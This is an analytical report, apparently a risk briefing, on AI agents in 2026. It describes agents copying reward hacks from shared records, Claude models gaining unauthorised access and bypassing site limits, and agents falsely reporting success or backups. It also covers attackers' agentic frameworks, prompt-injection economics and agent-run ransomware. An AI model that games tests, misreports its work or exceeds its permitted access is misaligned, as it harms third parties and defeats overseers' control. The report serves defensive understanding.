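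This is good evidence that a bare test environment exaggerates the risk from a commercial agent. However, OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and gives only the relative change. If the original rate were 10% of runs, a 100-fold reduction would leave 0.1%. A system prompt works by influencing the model's choices, so it is not a boundary independent of the model. A company that builds its own harness can't assume it will get the same reduction.

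### How cheating spreads between agents

As the attack on Hugging Face grew, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in. Many ran on the same model and had similar tasks, so they might have behaved alike without any messages. Finding out whether the messages influenced them would require an experiment that changes only the messages.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. An agent could also violate its instructions and cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

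Working alone, 7% of agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of previous work. When the record held a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect of a single accepted cheat varied between models:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
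|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

The 44% in the first row is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid attributes the gap to a sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When single agents were given that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given the sentence. It was an ordinary description of how the system worked, and many companies might put a similar one in an agent's instructions without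 much thought.

Rejecting the cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer, which kept bad code out of the product by approving only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected work stayed in the shared record as a working example to copy, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it still cheated. A company can avoid this by also removing rejected work from whatever its agents read.

Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially when they came early. With one cheater in a team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

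The habit carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the ordinary level. Starting a new session between tasks may therefore remove much of the influence, provided the agent's memory doesn't carry it over.

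Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating is not inevitable.

Most of the experiments used one model, all of them used programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. No one planted a cheat in a Google DeepMind case study that tbreak reported in September 2026. Researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. One agent found a weakness in the program that checked the proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread to all the remaining problems through a shared library. Some of the other agents checked the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints without human prompting.

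### Unintended actions outside the test environment

The Hugging Face incident involved hacking tasks, missing safeguards and a model that OpenAI never planned to sell. Anthropic's reports cover a wider range of conditions, including its staff's everyday use of its models.

The most serious cases still came from security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected the agents to the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python programmers install software.

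Anthropic identifies two recurring problems. The models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A company could accidentally cause the first problem by telling an agent that it is working on a test copy of a database and then connecting it to the live one.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, concerns milder behaviour. Anthropic groups the actions into four categories:

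- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- evading the limits on its own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

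These milder cases are more relevant to most companies than the Hugging Face attack, because an ordinary business agent could meet the same obstacles. An agent researching a supplier may find that a report costs money or that a website limits automated visits. Getting around the payment or the limit could break a contract or the law, and the company would be responsible even if it never learned what the agent had done.

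There are probably more cases than companies have published. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Researchers have also seen models use blackmail in simulations, although Anthropic reports substantial progress on its original tests of that behaviour.

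### Rare mistakes at high volume

Suppose a company's agents complete 50,000 tasks a day and take one seriously bad action per 100,000 tasks. That is one bad action every two days on average. If these actions occur independently, the chance of at least one is about 39% on any given day and about 97% over a week.

Testing before launch would probably miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks. A trial of 1,000 tasks would have only a 1% chance of including one. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in N tasks, a company needs about 3N test tasks without a failure, which is 300,000 in this case.

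| Rate of bad actions | Expected number at 50,000 tasks a day | Clean tests needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | 5 a day | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 tasks | 1 every 2 days | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 tasks | 1 every 20 days | 3,000,000 |

The 300,000 tests in the middle row amount to six days of the company's normal work. A company may not learn its agents' true failure rate until they are in live use, and then only if someone checks what they did.

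Published rates are hard to apply to a particular company. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found only the four serious incidents, or about one per 120 million. That rate is too low for an agent with broad access, because in many of the transcripts the agent had no internet access and so no chance to cause such an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a much higher rate from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Those runs combined hacking tasks, live internet access and disabled safeguards, so the rate is far too high for an agent that processes invoices.

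Figures from monitoring fall in between. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and a task may need many. If each task took 20, the company's 50,000 daily tasks would produce a million completions, and a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 100 attempts a day. This is an upper limit on attempts and a poor measure of harm, since many attempts would be trivial or would fail.

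When no attacker is searching for inputs that make an agent fail, its average failure rate is a fair guide to how often it will fail, as long as its tasks and tools stay the same.

The average is a poor guide to the worst day, though, because many agents can meet the same obstacle at once, so bad actions may come in clusters. If a purchasing database goes down for an afternoon, thousands of invoice agents may start looking for another way to finish, and Vaid's results suggest that agents sharing a record could copy the first one that finds a forbidden route. A company could average about one bad action every two days over six months, but have all 90 of them in one afternoon.

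The company has more control over how much harm each bad action does. It can give agents an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible, and limit how long they keep trying. It can also require a person to approve new contracts. The invoice agent might still try to renew a subscription every two days, but a person would need only a minute to read and refuse each request.

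## How do attackers use agents, and how are targets chosen?

Criminal and state groups now use language-model agents to carry out much of an intrusion, from looking for weak points in a network to copying data out. They do this with toolkits that security officials call agentic offensive frameworks. These toolkits began as aids for penetration testing, in which a company has someone attack its own systems to find and fix weaknesses, but criminals can use the same software to attack systems without the owner's permission.

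### What officials report

The best-known framework is ARTEX. According to the FBI's 13 November notice, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a developer released ARTEX as open-source software in July for authorised testing. Malicious groups were using it by August, against targets in finance, government, defence, health care, law and other sectors. In some intrusions, they gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation.

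The developer withdrew ARTEX in October after reports of abuse, but copies were already circulating. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet, some of which may belong to legitimate testers. The framework has no model of its own and works with models from many developers, so no single provider can stop its use. The FBI reports that inexpensive models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were the most common on the consoles that attackers controlled.

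The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed with an alert dated 30 November, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which names ARTEX and four other frameworks and reports numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) reports that the agency would not tell reporters how many federal agencies the attackers had breached.

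On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) extended the warning beyond ARTEX, which it treats as one example of a broader shift to largely automated attacks. It reports that these campaigns against critical infrastructure had begun by October.

US agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, including in these notices, as Constantin (2026) explains in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. Elsewhere the term usually means a system far more capable than any person, and the notices don't claim that attackers have one.

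The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made its own statement on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributes the rise largely to freely available frameworks combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

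Only three weeks earlier, officials had pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws but said that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The two statements may describe different things, since an attacker can use AI without exploiting a newly discovered flaw.

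Google's researchers describe a similar progression. In September, they had seen only the more advanced attackers beginning to give agents whole sequences of work. By mid-November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as increasingly deploying autonomous frameworks of several agents. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both state-backed groups and criminals were doing so.

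### Familiar techniques, many more attempts

CISA maintains that the frameworks increase the speed of attacks, the number of organisations attacked and the variety of paths attackers try, but don't change the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. The NCSC agrees that none of the weaknesses is new. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it also considers AI unlikely to change attackers' basic goals.

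OpenAI's *Defense Factory* argues that fleets of long-running agents can exploit flaws faster and more widely than a security process that depends on people can find and fix them. In effect, OpenAI claims that human attention still limits most defenders but no longer limits attackers. The paper adds that agents can retain what they learn between sessions and link several flaws into attacks that were previously impractical.

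These positions differ less than they seem to. Suppose a human intruder has time to try a company's three most likely entry points, each with a 5% chance of working. The intruder has about a 14% chance of getting in. If an agent tries those three and 200 neglected ones, each with only a 0.2% chance of working, its chance of getting in is about 43%, assuming the chances are independent. The agent is about three times as likely to get in, even though it has used no new technique and found no new kind of weakness.

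The FBI reports that the ARTEX framework is particularly effective against peripheral systems, such as supplier portals, old services and applications built by individual business units, which get less attention than a company's main products. A company may have tolerated a weak point there for years because intruders were unlikely to spend the time attacking it. The NCSC similarly advises organisations to prepare for an attacker that "never needs a break and never gets tired of asking".

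The sources disagree mainly about defence. Martin reports that the NCSC believes good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, while OpenAI considers conventional defence insufficient on its own. The agencies have better evidence because they draw on incidents they have handled. OpenAI sells the kind of model it recommends to defenders, and its diagrams of attack chains and of the race between attackers and defenders are illustrative and do not show measured data. But the agencies' claim applies only to companies that have the right measures in place. A company that takes a month to install an urgent update may have avoided harm through luck before, but it is now at greater risk.

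CISA's claim that the vulnerabilities are unchanged may not stay true for long. Greig describes an Amazon report in which Chinese hackers allegedly used Cairn, another framework CISA names, to find a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) while breaching universities in Asia. If agents can find such flaws routinely, installing updates promptly will protect companies less, because no update will exist yet. The NCSC has since published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

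### How much people still direct

In November 2025, Anthropic published the first detailed account of a state group delegating most of an intrusion to an agent. It judged that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

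People still made a few very important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, and decided what data to take. They also had to check the results, because the model's reports of success were sometimes false, such as when credentials it reported obtaining did not work. Later retellings tend to leave out this human role. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* concludes from the campaign that the adversary no longer needs a human to connect pieces of information. That may be true of the tactical work, but in Anthropic's account people still directed the campaign.

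By late 2026, people seem to have had less to do once an attack was under way. The FBI says ARTEX turns goals that a person writes in ordinary language into commands that agents carry out with minimal further human involvement. According to Greig, Google describes Cairn as starting from a target's network address. In both accounts, the operator supplies the target and the agents work out how to reach it.

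*An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas at Austin, summarises a July 2026 case investigated by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group. A Chinese-speaking operator sent an agent one instruction through a messaging app and left it to work. The agent looked through known software flaws, weighed how severe each was against how widely companies had deployed the product, and picked a new target itself.

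Investigators could see all this because the agent had accidentally exposed its own files to the internet. The case shows that an operator can leave the choice of targets to an agent, but it can't show how often agents choose targets, because such detailed evidence is rare and more likely to come from careless operations. An operator who leaves the choice to an agent decides at most what kind of victim is acceptable, and may not know who the victims are until the agent has attacked them.

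Sources also disagree about how much skill an operator needs. The FBI warns that people with minimal technical expertise can run complex operations against several targets at once. *Threat actor leverages AI to breach FortiGate devices*, by the incident response firm Arete, concludes from a campaign against a common brand of firewall that AI improves efficiency at scale but does not replace technical skill. Both could be right, since an unskilled operator with an agent can attack many organisations and succeed against those with weak defences, while breaching a well-defended one may still take an expert. If so, the frameworks mainly change how many organisations are worth an attacker's time.

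### When an attack pays

An attack for profit is worth making when its expected return exceeds its cost:

*p* × *V* > *c*

A victim is worth attacking only if *V* > *c*/*p*, where *V* is what the attacker collects if the attack succeeds, *p* is the chance that it succeeds, and *c* is the cost of the attempt.

Here *p* is the chance that the whole attack succeeds, including that the victim pays. Suppose one attempt in eight gets in, and 15% of those victims pay, as in Coveware's cases of theft without encryption. Then *p* is about 2%. If an attempt takes $5,000 worth of a skilled crew's time, the attack is profitable only against victims who would pay more than $250,000. If agents cut the cost to $100, the threshold falls to $5,000.

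The number of victims can change much more than the attacker's profit, because there are far more small organisations than large ones. The figures below are invented and hold *p* at 2%.

| What a victim would yield | Number of such victims | Expected profit per attempt at a cost of $5,000 | Expected profit per attempt at a cost of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 100 | $15,000 | $19,900 |
| $100,000 | 1,000 | A loss of $3,000 | $1,900 |
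| $10,000 | 10,000 | A loss of $4,800 | $100 |

At the higher cost, 100 organisations are worth attacking, for an expected profit of $1.5 million. At the lower cost, all 11,100 are worth attacking, and the expected profit roughly triples to about $4.9 million.

The large victims are no safer than before. Each is still worth nearly 200 times as much to the attacker as one of the smallest, so an attacker who could make only 100 attempts would still choose them. Limited human attention protects small companies. A crew that can handle 20 intrusions a month will pass over a small company even when attacking it would be profitable, because the crew could earn more elsewhere in the same time. Agents lower the cost of each attempt and let one crew make many attempts at once, and small companies lose their protection only when both change.

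How far costs have fallen is uncertain. In the best direct comparison, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents and ten professionals, with permission, on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own system, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and outperformed nine of the ten professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional.

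At that ratio, a $5,000 attack would cost $1,500, and the threshold would fall from $250,000 to $75,000, a much smaller drop than in the invented example. The hourly comparison probably understates the change since then, because agents can work in parallel, cheaper models have become more capable, and the attackers in the FBI's account favour inexpensive ones. But the agents that Lin and colleagues tested raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with tasks involving a graphical interface, and an operator has to pay for that wasted effort too.

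After a break-in, someone also has to work out what the stolen data is worth, negotiate, and launder the payment. If that costs another *m* dollars for each success, the threshold becomes *m* + *c*/*p*. With *m* at $8,000 and the other figures as before, cheap agents make an attack worthwhile only against victims who would yield more than $13,000, so the 10,000 smallest organisations in the table are no longer worth attacking. The smallest organisations therefore become targets only if agents also take over the extortion.

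*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini et al., 2025) predicted that language models would let attackers tailor both the exploits they use and the threats they make. Previously, criminals who wanted many victims had to treat them all alike. They looked for a flaw in software with millions of users, and their ransomware made the same threat to everyone. The paper argued that models could find easy flaws in thousands of less popular products, each with perhaps thousands of users, and then read each victim's files to decide what to threaten.

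To test the second half, they gave a model the emails of Enron, the collapsed US energy company, a public dataset that researchers often use for testing. Without human help, the model found highly sensitive personal information, including evidence of an executive's affair with another employee. A human blackmailer could have found the same messages, but reading thousands of ordinary people's mailboxes would rarely have been worth the effort. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their attacks were still too expensive to run widely, but expected the incentive to grow as models became cheaper.

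### What the victims of 2026 have in common

If attacks have become cheaper, there should be more of them, and small organisations should make up a growing share of the victims. The evidence that attacks have increased is fairly good. The NCSC reported a marked rise, and incident response firms told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, according to Greig. The firms did not attribute every extra breach to agents, but the timing is consistent with agents contributing to the increase.

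The second prediction is much harder to check. Officials and reporters mostly name large victims. The FBI cites attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which thieves took the personal information of about 67,000 people. Greig lists recent breaches at several US federal departments, the CIA and the federal courts, although the list doesn't establish that agents were involved in each one. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because large victims would remain the most attractive even if costs collapsed. Breaches at government departments are also more likely to make the news than breaches at dental practices.

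Counts from response firms have a similar bias. Reuters reported that overwhelmed firms were turning victims away, and a firm that can't take every case may well favour its larger clients. The counts could then leave out the small victims that the prediction is about.

Payment figures are at best weak evidence. The median payment in Coveware's data halved in the second quarter of 2026 while the average rose, which could mean that criminals were collecting from smaller victims and a few very rich ones. But that quarter ended before the developer released ARTEX, and a large company can also make a small payment. A proper test would compare victims' sizes before and after September, including victims that never hired a response firm.

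A small company can also be a valuable target because of its customers. The FBI warns that agents can systematically map which organisations trust one another and use a weaker supplier to reach a richer target. In its example, an attack on users of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a backup service, gave the attackers more than 2,250 downstream tenants (separate customer accounts) to try. The FBI originally said the attack had enabled access to these tenants, but JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint from six days later, refers only to attempted sign-ins, so 2,250 is not a reliable count of breached tenants.

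For state groups, *V* is the value of the intelligence, and a government's priorities largely determine the list of targets. Google saw Cairn in intrusions at US aerospace companies, and Microsoft has evidence that prominent Chinese state-backed groups now use ARTEX, according to Greig. Cheaper attacks probably won't change whom these groups most want to spy on, but they let a group get sooner to the subcontractors and universities lower on its list.

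### Attacks that wait for a victim

Opportunistic malware reaches many victims with little effort but usually collects only a small amount from each. A ransomware crew picks a company that can pay and spends hours of skilled work on it. An attacker can use an agent to reach many victims, as malware does, while tailoring the attack to each one to some extent.

Attackers who plant hidden instructions choose a location, such as a web page or a shared document, rather than a specific victim. The instructions may hijack any agent that reads them.

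| Attack | What determines the victim | Cost of one more victim | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic malware | Who has the flaw or opens the file | Almost nothing | Anyone running the vulnerable software |
| Hand-picked ransomware | Criminals' judgement of who can pay, and what access brokers have for sale | Hours or days of skilled work | Companies with money and a way in |
| Attacker's agent | A person's instruction, or the agent's own choice within it | Model fees and some supervision | Large companies first, then smaller ones with weak defences or valuable customers |
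| Planted content | Which agents read it | Almost nothing | Companies whose agents read outside material and have wide access |

An attacker pays for planted content only once, however many agents read it. The attack is profitable when *n* × *p* × *V* exceeds *c*, where *n* is the number of agents that read the content, *p* is the probability that each follows its instructions, *V* is the average value of a hijacked agent to the attacker, and *c* is the cost of preparing the content. If 10,000 agents read a page that cost $100 to prepare and 0.1% of them follow its instructions, the attacker can expect to hijack ten agents and will profit if they yield more than $10 each on average. The attack can therefore be profitable at a success rate that would be useless against a single chosen company.

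A company's size and fame therefore matter less than what its agents read and can access. Criminals might never single out a ten-person firm, but if its agent browses the web and has access to its bank account, the agent may come across an attack on its own. Closing an outward channel or adding a payment limit reduces *V* for that firm, regardless of who wrote the malicious instructions.

Some evidence suggests that people are planting more of this material. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* cites an April 2026 Google study that searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for hidden instructions. Google found harmless pranks, attempts to manipulate search rankings and attempts to steal data. Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The study counted attempts, and Sophos added that they had not yet caused a widely understood, large-scale disaster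 at a company. The increase is also much smaller than the jump in intrusions that officials reported that autumn.

Attackers can also aim planted content at specific victims. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through a believable story. Writing such a story depends on knowing the reader. A fraudster who sends a false invoice to one company's invoice agent has chosen a victim as deliberately as a ransomware crew does, and could have an agent write a different invoice for each of a thousand companies.

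Attackers sometimes choose targets for reasons other than profit or espionage. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face because they were looking for clues about how a scorer would judge their work.

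## How does extortion change when agents do the work?

After breaking in, an extortionist has to find something the victim would pay to protect, then steal or encrypt it, set a ransom, and negotiate. If people have to do all of that by hand, an easy break-in won't make a small company worth extorting. Criminals have now used agents for most of this work too, although one agent made a mistake that left its victim with no reason to pay.

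### The 2025 data-theft campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month, among them government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal encrypted nothing and relied entirely on the threat of exposure.

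The criminal told the agent that the work was authorised security testing and gave it a file of preferred methods. Within those instructions, the agent made many decisions itself. It searched the internet for vulnerable systems, decided how to get further into each network, chose which data to take, and wrote threats tailored to each victim. It also analysed the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. Anthropic gives the range of demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but also says that some exceeded $500,000.

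Anthropic concludes that one operator with an agent can have the impact of a whole criminal team. The number of victims is evidence that one operator can handle a team's workload, but Anthropic doesn't report whether any victims paid. At the 15% payment rate that Coveware later recorded for data theft without encryption, two or three of them would have paid.

Anthropic banned the accounts when it discovered the operation, but by then the criminal had already reached most or all of the victims. Anthropic also began building an automated filter for this kind of activity and shared technical evidence with others who might see the same attacker. A ban works only if the criminal depends on the provider's service and the provider notices the abuse.

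### JADEPUFFER

In July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first ransomware attack that a language model ran from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent broke into a neglected server used for building AI applications, then moved on to its real target, a company's production database. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note, then deleted entire databases.

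The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it. Nobody could have decrypted the records, so paying the ransom would not have recovered them. The agent also claimed in its code that it had backed up the deleted data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence that it had. A victim who believed the claim might have paid to recover data that no longer existed.

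Sysdig can't even tell whether the payment address belonged to the attacker or to a stranger. The address matches an example that appears throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin.

Sysdig's evidence that a model was choosing the steps is fairly strong. The agent issued more than 600 distinct commands, explained its reasons in comments, and responded to errors with corrections specific to each one. In one case it went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds.

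It is harder to establish whether the attack was fully autonomous. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who objects that many reports lost sight of the person directing the agent. Walton considers that person unskilled because they launched an attack without making sure anyone would keep the key. He also says the attacker gave no Bitcoin address, but this conflicts with Sysdig's account of the note.

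Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions or where the administrator password it used on the database came from, so a person may have done important preparation. Walton is right that someone launched the agent and is responsible for it. But his objection doesn't contradict Sysdig's main finding, which is about who carried out the attack. If anything, that finding is more worrying if the operator was unskilled, because the agent then got that far without expert help.

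An agent that loses the decryption key is worse for the victim than a competent criminal, because paying won't recover the data. Backups are then the only remedy. In Sophos's 2026 survey, 66% of organisations whose data attackers had encrypted recovered it from backups, up 12 percentage points in a year.

### Ransomware crews that share the work with agents

Established crews seem to give agents a narrower role. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes Sophos's investigation of the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware. Sophos recovered records from an AI coding assistant showing that the criminals gave agents stolen logins, targets and objectives. The agents explored the victims' networks, collected more passwords and moved between machines with little supervision. In some networks, the agents gained control of the central account-management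 system. Three of those victims later appeared on the group's leak site, which names organisations it is extorting.

People kept control of the initial break-in and the release of the ransomware. That was sensible, since an error in the release could destroy the data the crew wants to ransom, as happened in the JADEPUFFER case.

The group started out using Anthropic's models almost exclusively, but later also used models from xAI and Moonshot and the coding assistant's own. Sophos suggests the change may reflect a move from building tools to carrying out intrusions. With several providers in use, a ban by one would no longer have stopped the group.

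Investigators rarely have records like these. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a November 2026 report by the security company Bitdefender on an attacker who used the 3AM ransomware against a British school and then reached other schools connected to it. Bitdefender infers that a person chose each task and a model handled the retries. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether it changed one detail or the whole command, while moving to a new task took minutes.

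The timing fits Bitdefender's explanation, but only nine retries were measured. The company never had access to the attacker's machine and can't rule out that a person was copying commands to and from a chatbot, which would be AI assistance without an agent.

### PromptLock and the problem of evidence

Criminals did not create PromptLock, which is often cited as the first AI-powered ransomware. ESET (2025), a security company, found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. The program used a language model and could steal and encrypt files.

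NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that the samples came from a research prototype that doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues built to demonstrate that language models could carry out complete attacks. ESET corrected its report on 3 September 2025, saying that the link to NYU supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. ESET still calls the samples the first known AI-powered ransomware, which reasonably describes the software but can mislead readers into thinking there were victims.

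A malicious file shows that someone built a tool, but not that anyone used it in a crime. Anthropic had the criminal's accounts, Sysdig captured the agent's commands, and Sophos could match its records to organisations named on a leak site. The evidence for these three cases is therefore better than the initial evidence for PromptLock, even though all three companies sell AI or security products.

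Victims' impressions are much less reliable. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covers a 2026 survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security company Semperis. Among those whose organisations had suffered ransomware attacks, 84% said that criminals had used AI. But if Bitdefender could not tell from a detailed investigation which model an attacker had used, or exactly how, most victims probably can't either. In the same survey, 44% said that attackers had exploited the victim's own AI systems. Some of these systems may have been hijacked agents, but the category could include much else.

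### Which stages agents have taken over

The three best-documented criminal cases divide the work differently.

| Stage | Claude Code campaign | JADEPUFFER | Aur0ra | Evidence overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Agent, using the criminal's methods | Agent, possibly with passwords from its operator | People | Agents do it |
| Finding what hurts | Agent | Agent ranked the databases | Agents explored the network | Agents do it |
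| Theft or encryption | Agent stole data | Agent encrypted data but lost the key; theft unconfirmed | People released the ransomware | Agents do it, not always competently |
| Setting the demand | Agent | Agent wrote the note; who set the amount is unknown | Not reported | Agents do it in at least one case |
| Negotiation | Not reported | Not reported | An operator agreed a payment | No clear case of an agent doing it |

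Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, describes an attacker who used hundreds of agents against print-management servers. The agents compromised at least 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds and 395 in total, across 48 countries. A human crew could not have extorted 395 organisations at once, so the stages after entry would have become the bottleneck.

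Agents can also help a criminal create file-encrypting ransomware without taking part in an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a seller who relied on Claude to build ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200 to other criminals, who still had to run their own attacks.

Less is public about negotiation. CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K* reports on a misconfigured server that exposed an Aur0ra operator's tools, AI-assisted planning, and negotiation panel, where the operator and a victim had agreed on a payment. This is one negotiation by one crew, so it doesn't show that agents never negotiate. A model can write the messages, and some criminal platforms already sell call scripts and letters to their affiliates. But one bad reply can lose a large payment, so a crew has a reason to keep a person involved even when an agent drafts the text.

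### Reading the stolen files

Agents may change extortion most by reading the stolen data. Attackers can copy hundreds of gigabytes in a night, but people can't read that much in the few days before a deadline, so attackers often threatened to publish data without knowing what was in it.

*ИИ-вымогатели* (Самусенко, 2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reports that a ransomware group called TITAN claims to have its own AI tool that ranks stolen documents by how much damage they could do, sets the highest ransom the victim could afford, and processes up to 700 GB in less than an hour. If the average file were 1 MB, that would be 700,000 files, and a person who spent a minute on each would need nearly six years of full-time work.

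Nobody has confirmed the claim, and TITAN has an interest in frightening victims and attracting affiliates. But some evidence supports the general trend. Leaked chats show that members of The Gentlemen, one of the most active ransomware groups of 2026, discussed building a similar tool. *Ransomware & IA* (Marchive, 2026) also reports that extortionists use AI to put a value on stolen data. A ban by an AI provider would not stop a tool that runs on a group's own machines.

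Finding the worst file strengthens the threat, but the victim still has to believe that paying will prevent publication. A simple formula separates the two. If *L* is the loss from publication, *r* is the chance of publication if the victim refuses to pay, and *s* is the chance if it pays, the most a victim should pay to prevent the loss is:

*L* × (*r* − *s*)

Suppose publication would cost a company $2 million, and the company believes publication is 90% likely if it refuses to pay and 20% likely if it pays (*s*). It should pay at most $1.4 million. If it then learns that criminals often break their promises and raises its estimate of *s* to 60%, the limit falls to $600,000. If an agent then found files twice as damaging, the limit would rise to only $1.2 million.

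Events in 2026 gave victims good reason to raise that estimate. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes a leak of internal chats from a group that specialises in stealing data without encrypting it. The chats identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret. Coveware also points out that paying rarely removes a company's legal duty to report a breach, so part of the loss would happen anyway.

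The kind of data stolen also limits how much a model can help an extortionist. According to Hinton, the security company GuidePoint tracked payments to the ShinyHunters group averaging about $600,000 per victim in 2026. Another group, Cl0p, named about 71 victims in its latest campaign, but by late September GuidePoint had confirmed no payments. Cl0p had mostly taken engineering files and product specifications, which put less regulatory pressure on victims to pay than customers' personal data does. A model can find the most damaging document in an archive, but this doesn't help if all the documents are harmless. It probably helps most when a few sensitive messages are buried in a large, mixed collection such as a company's email.

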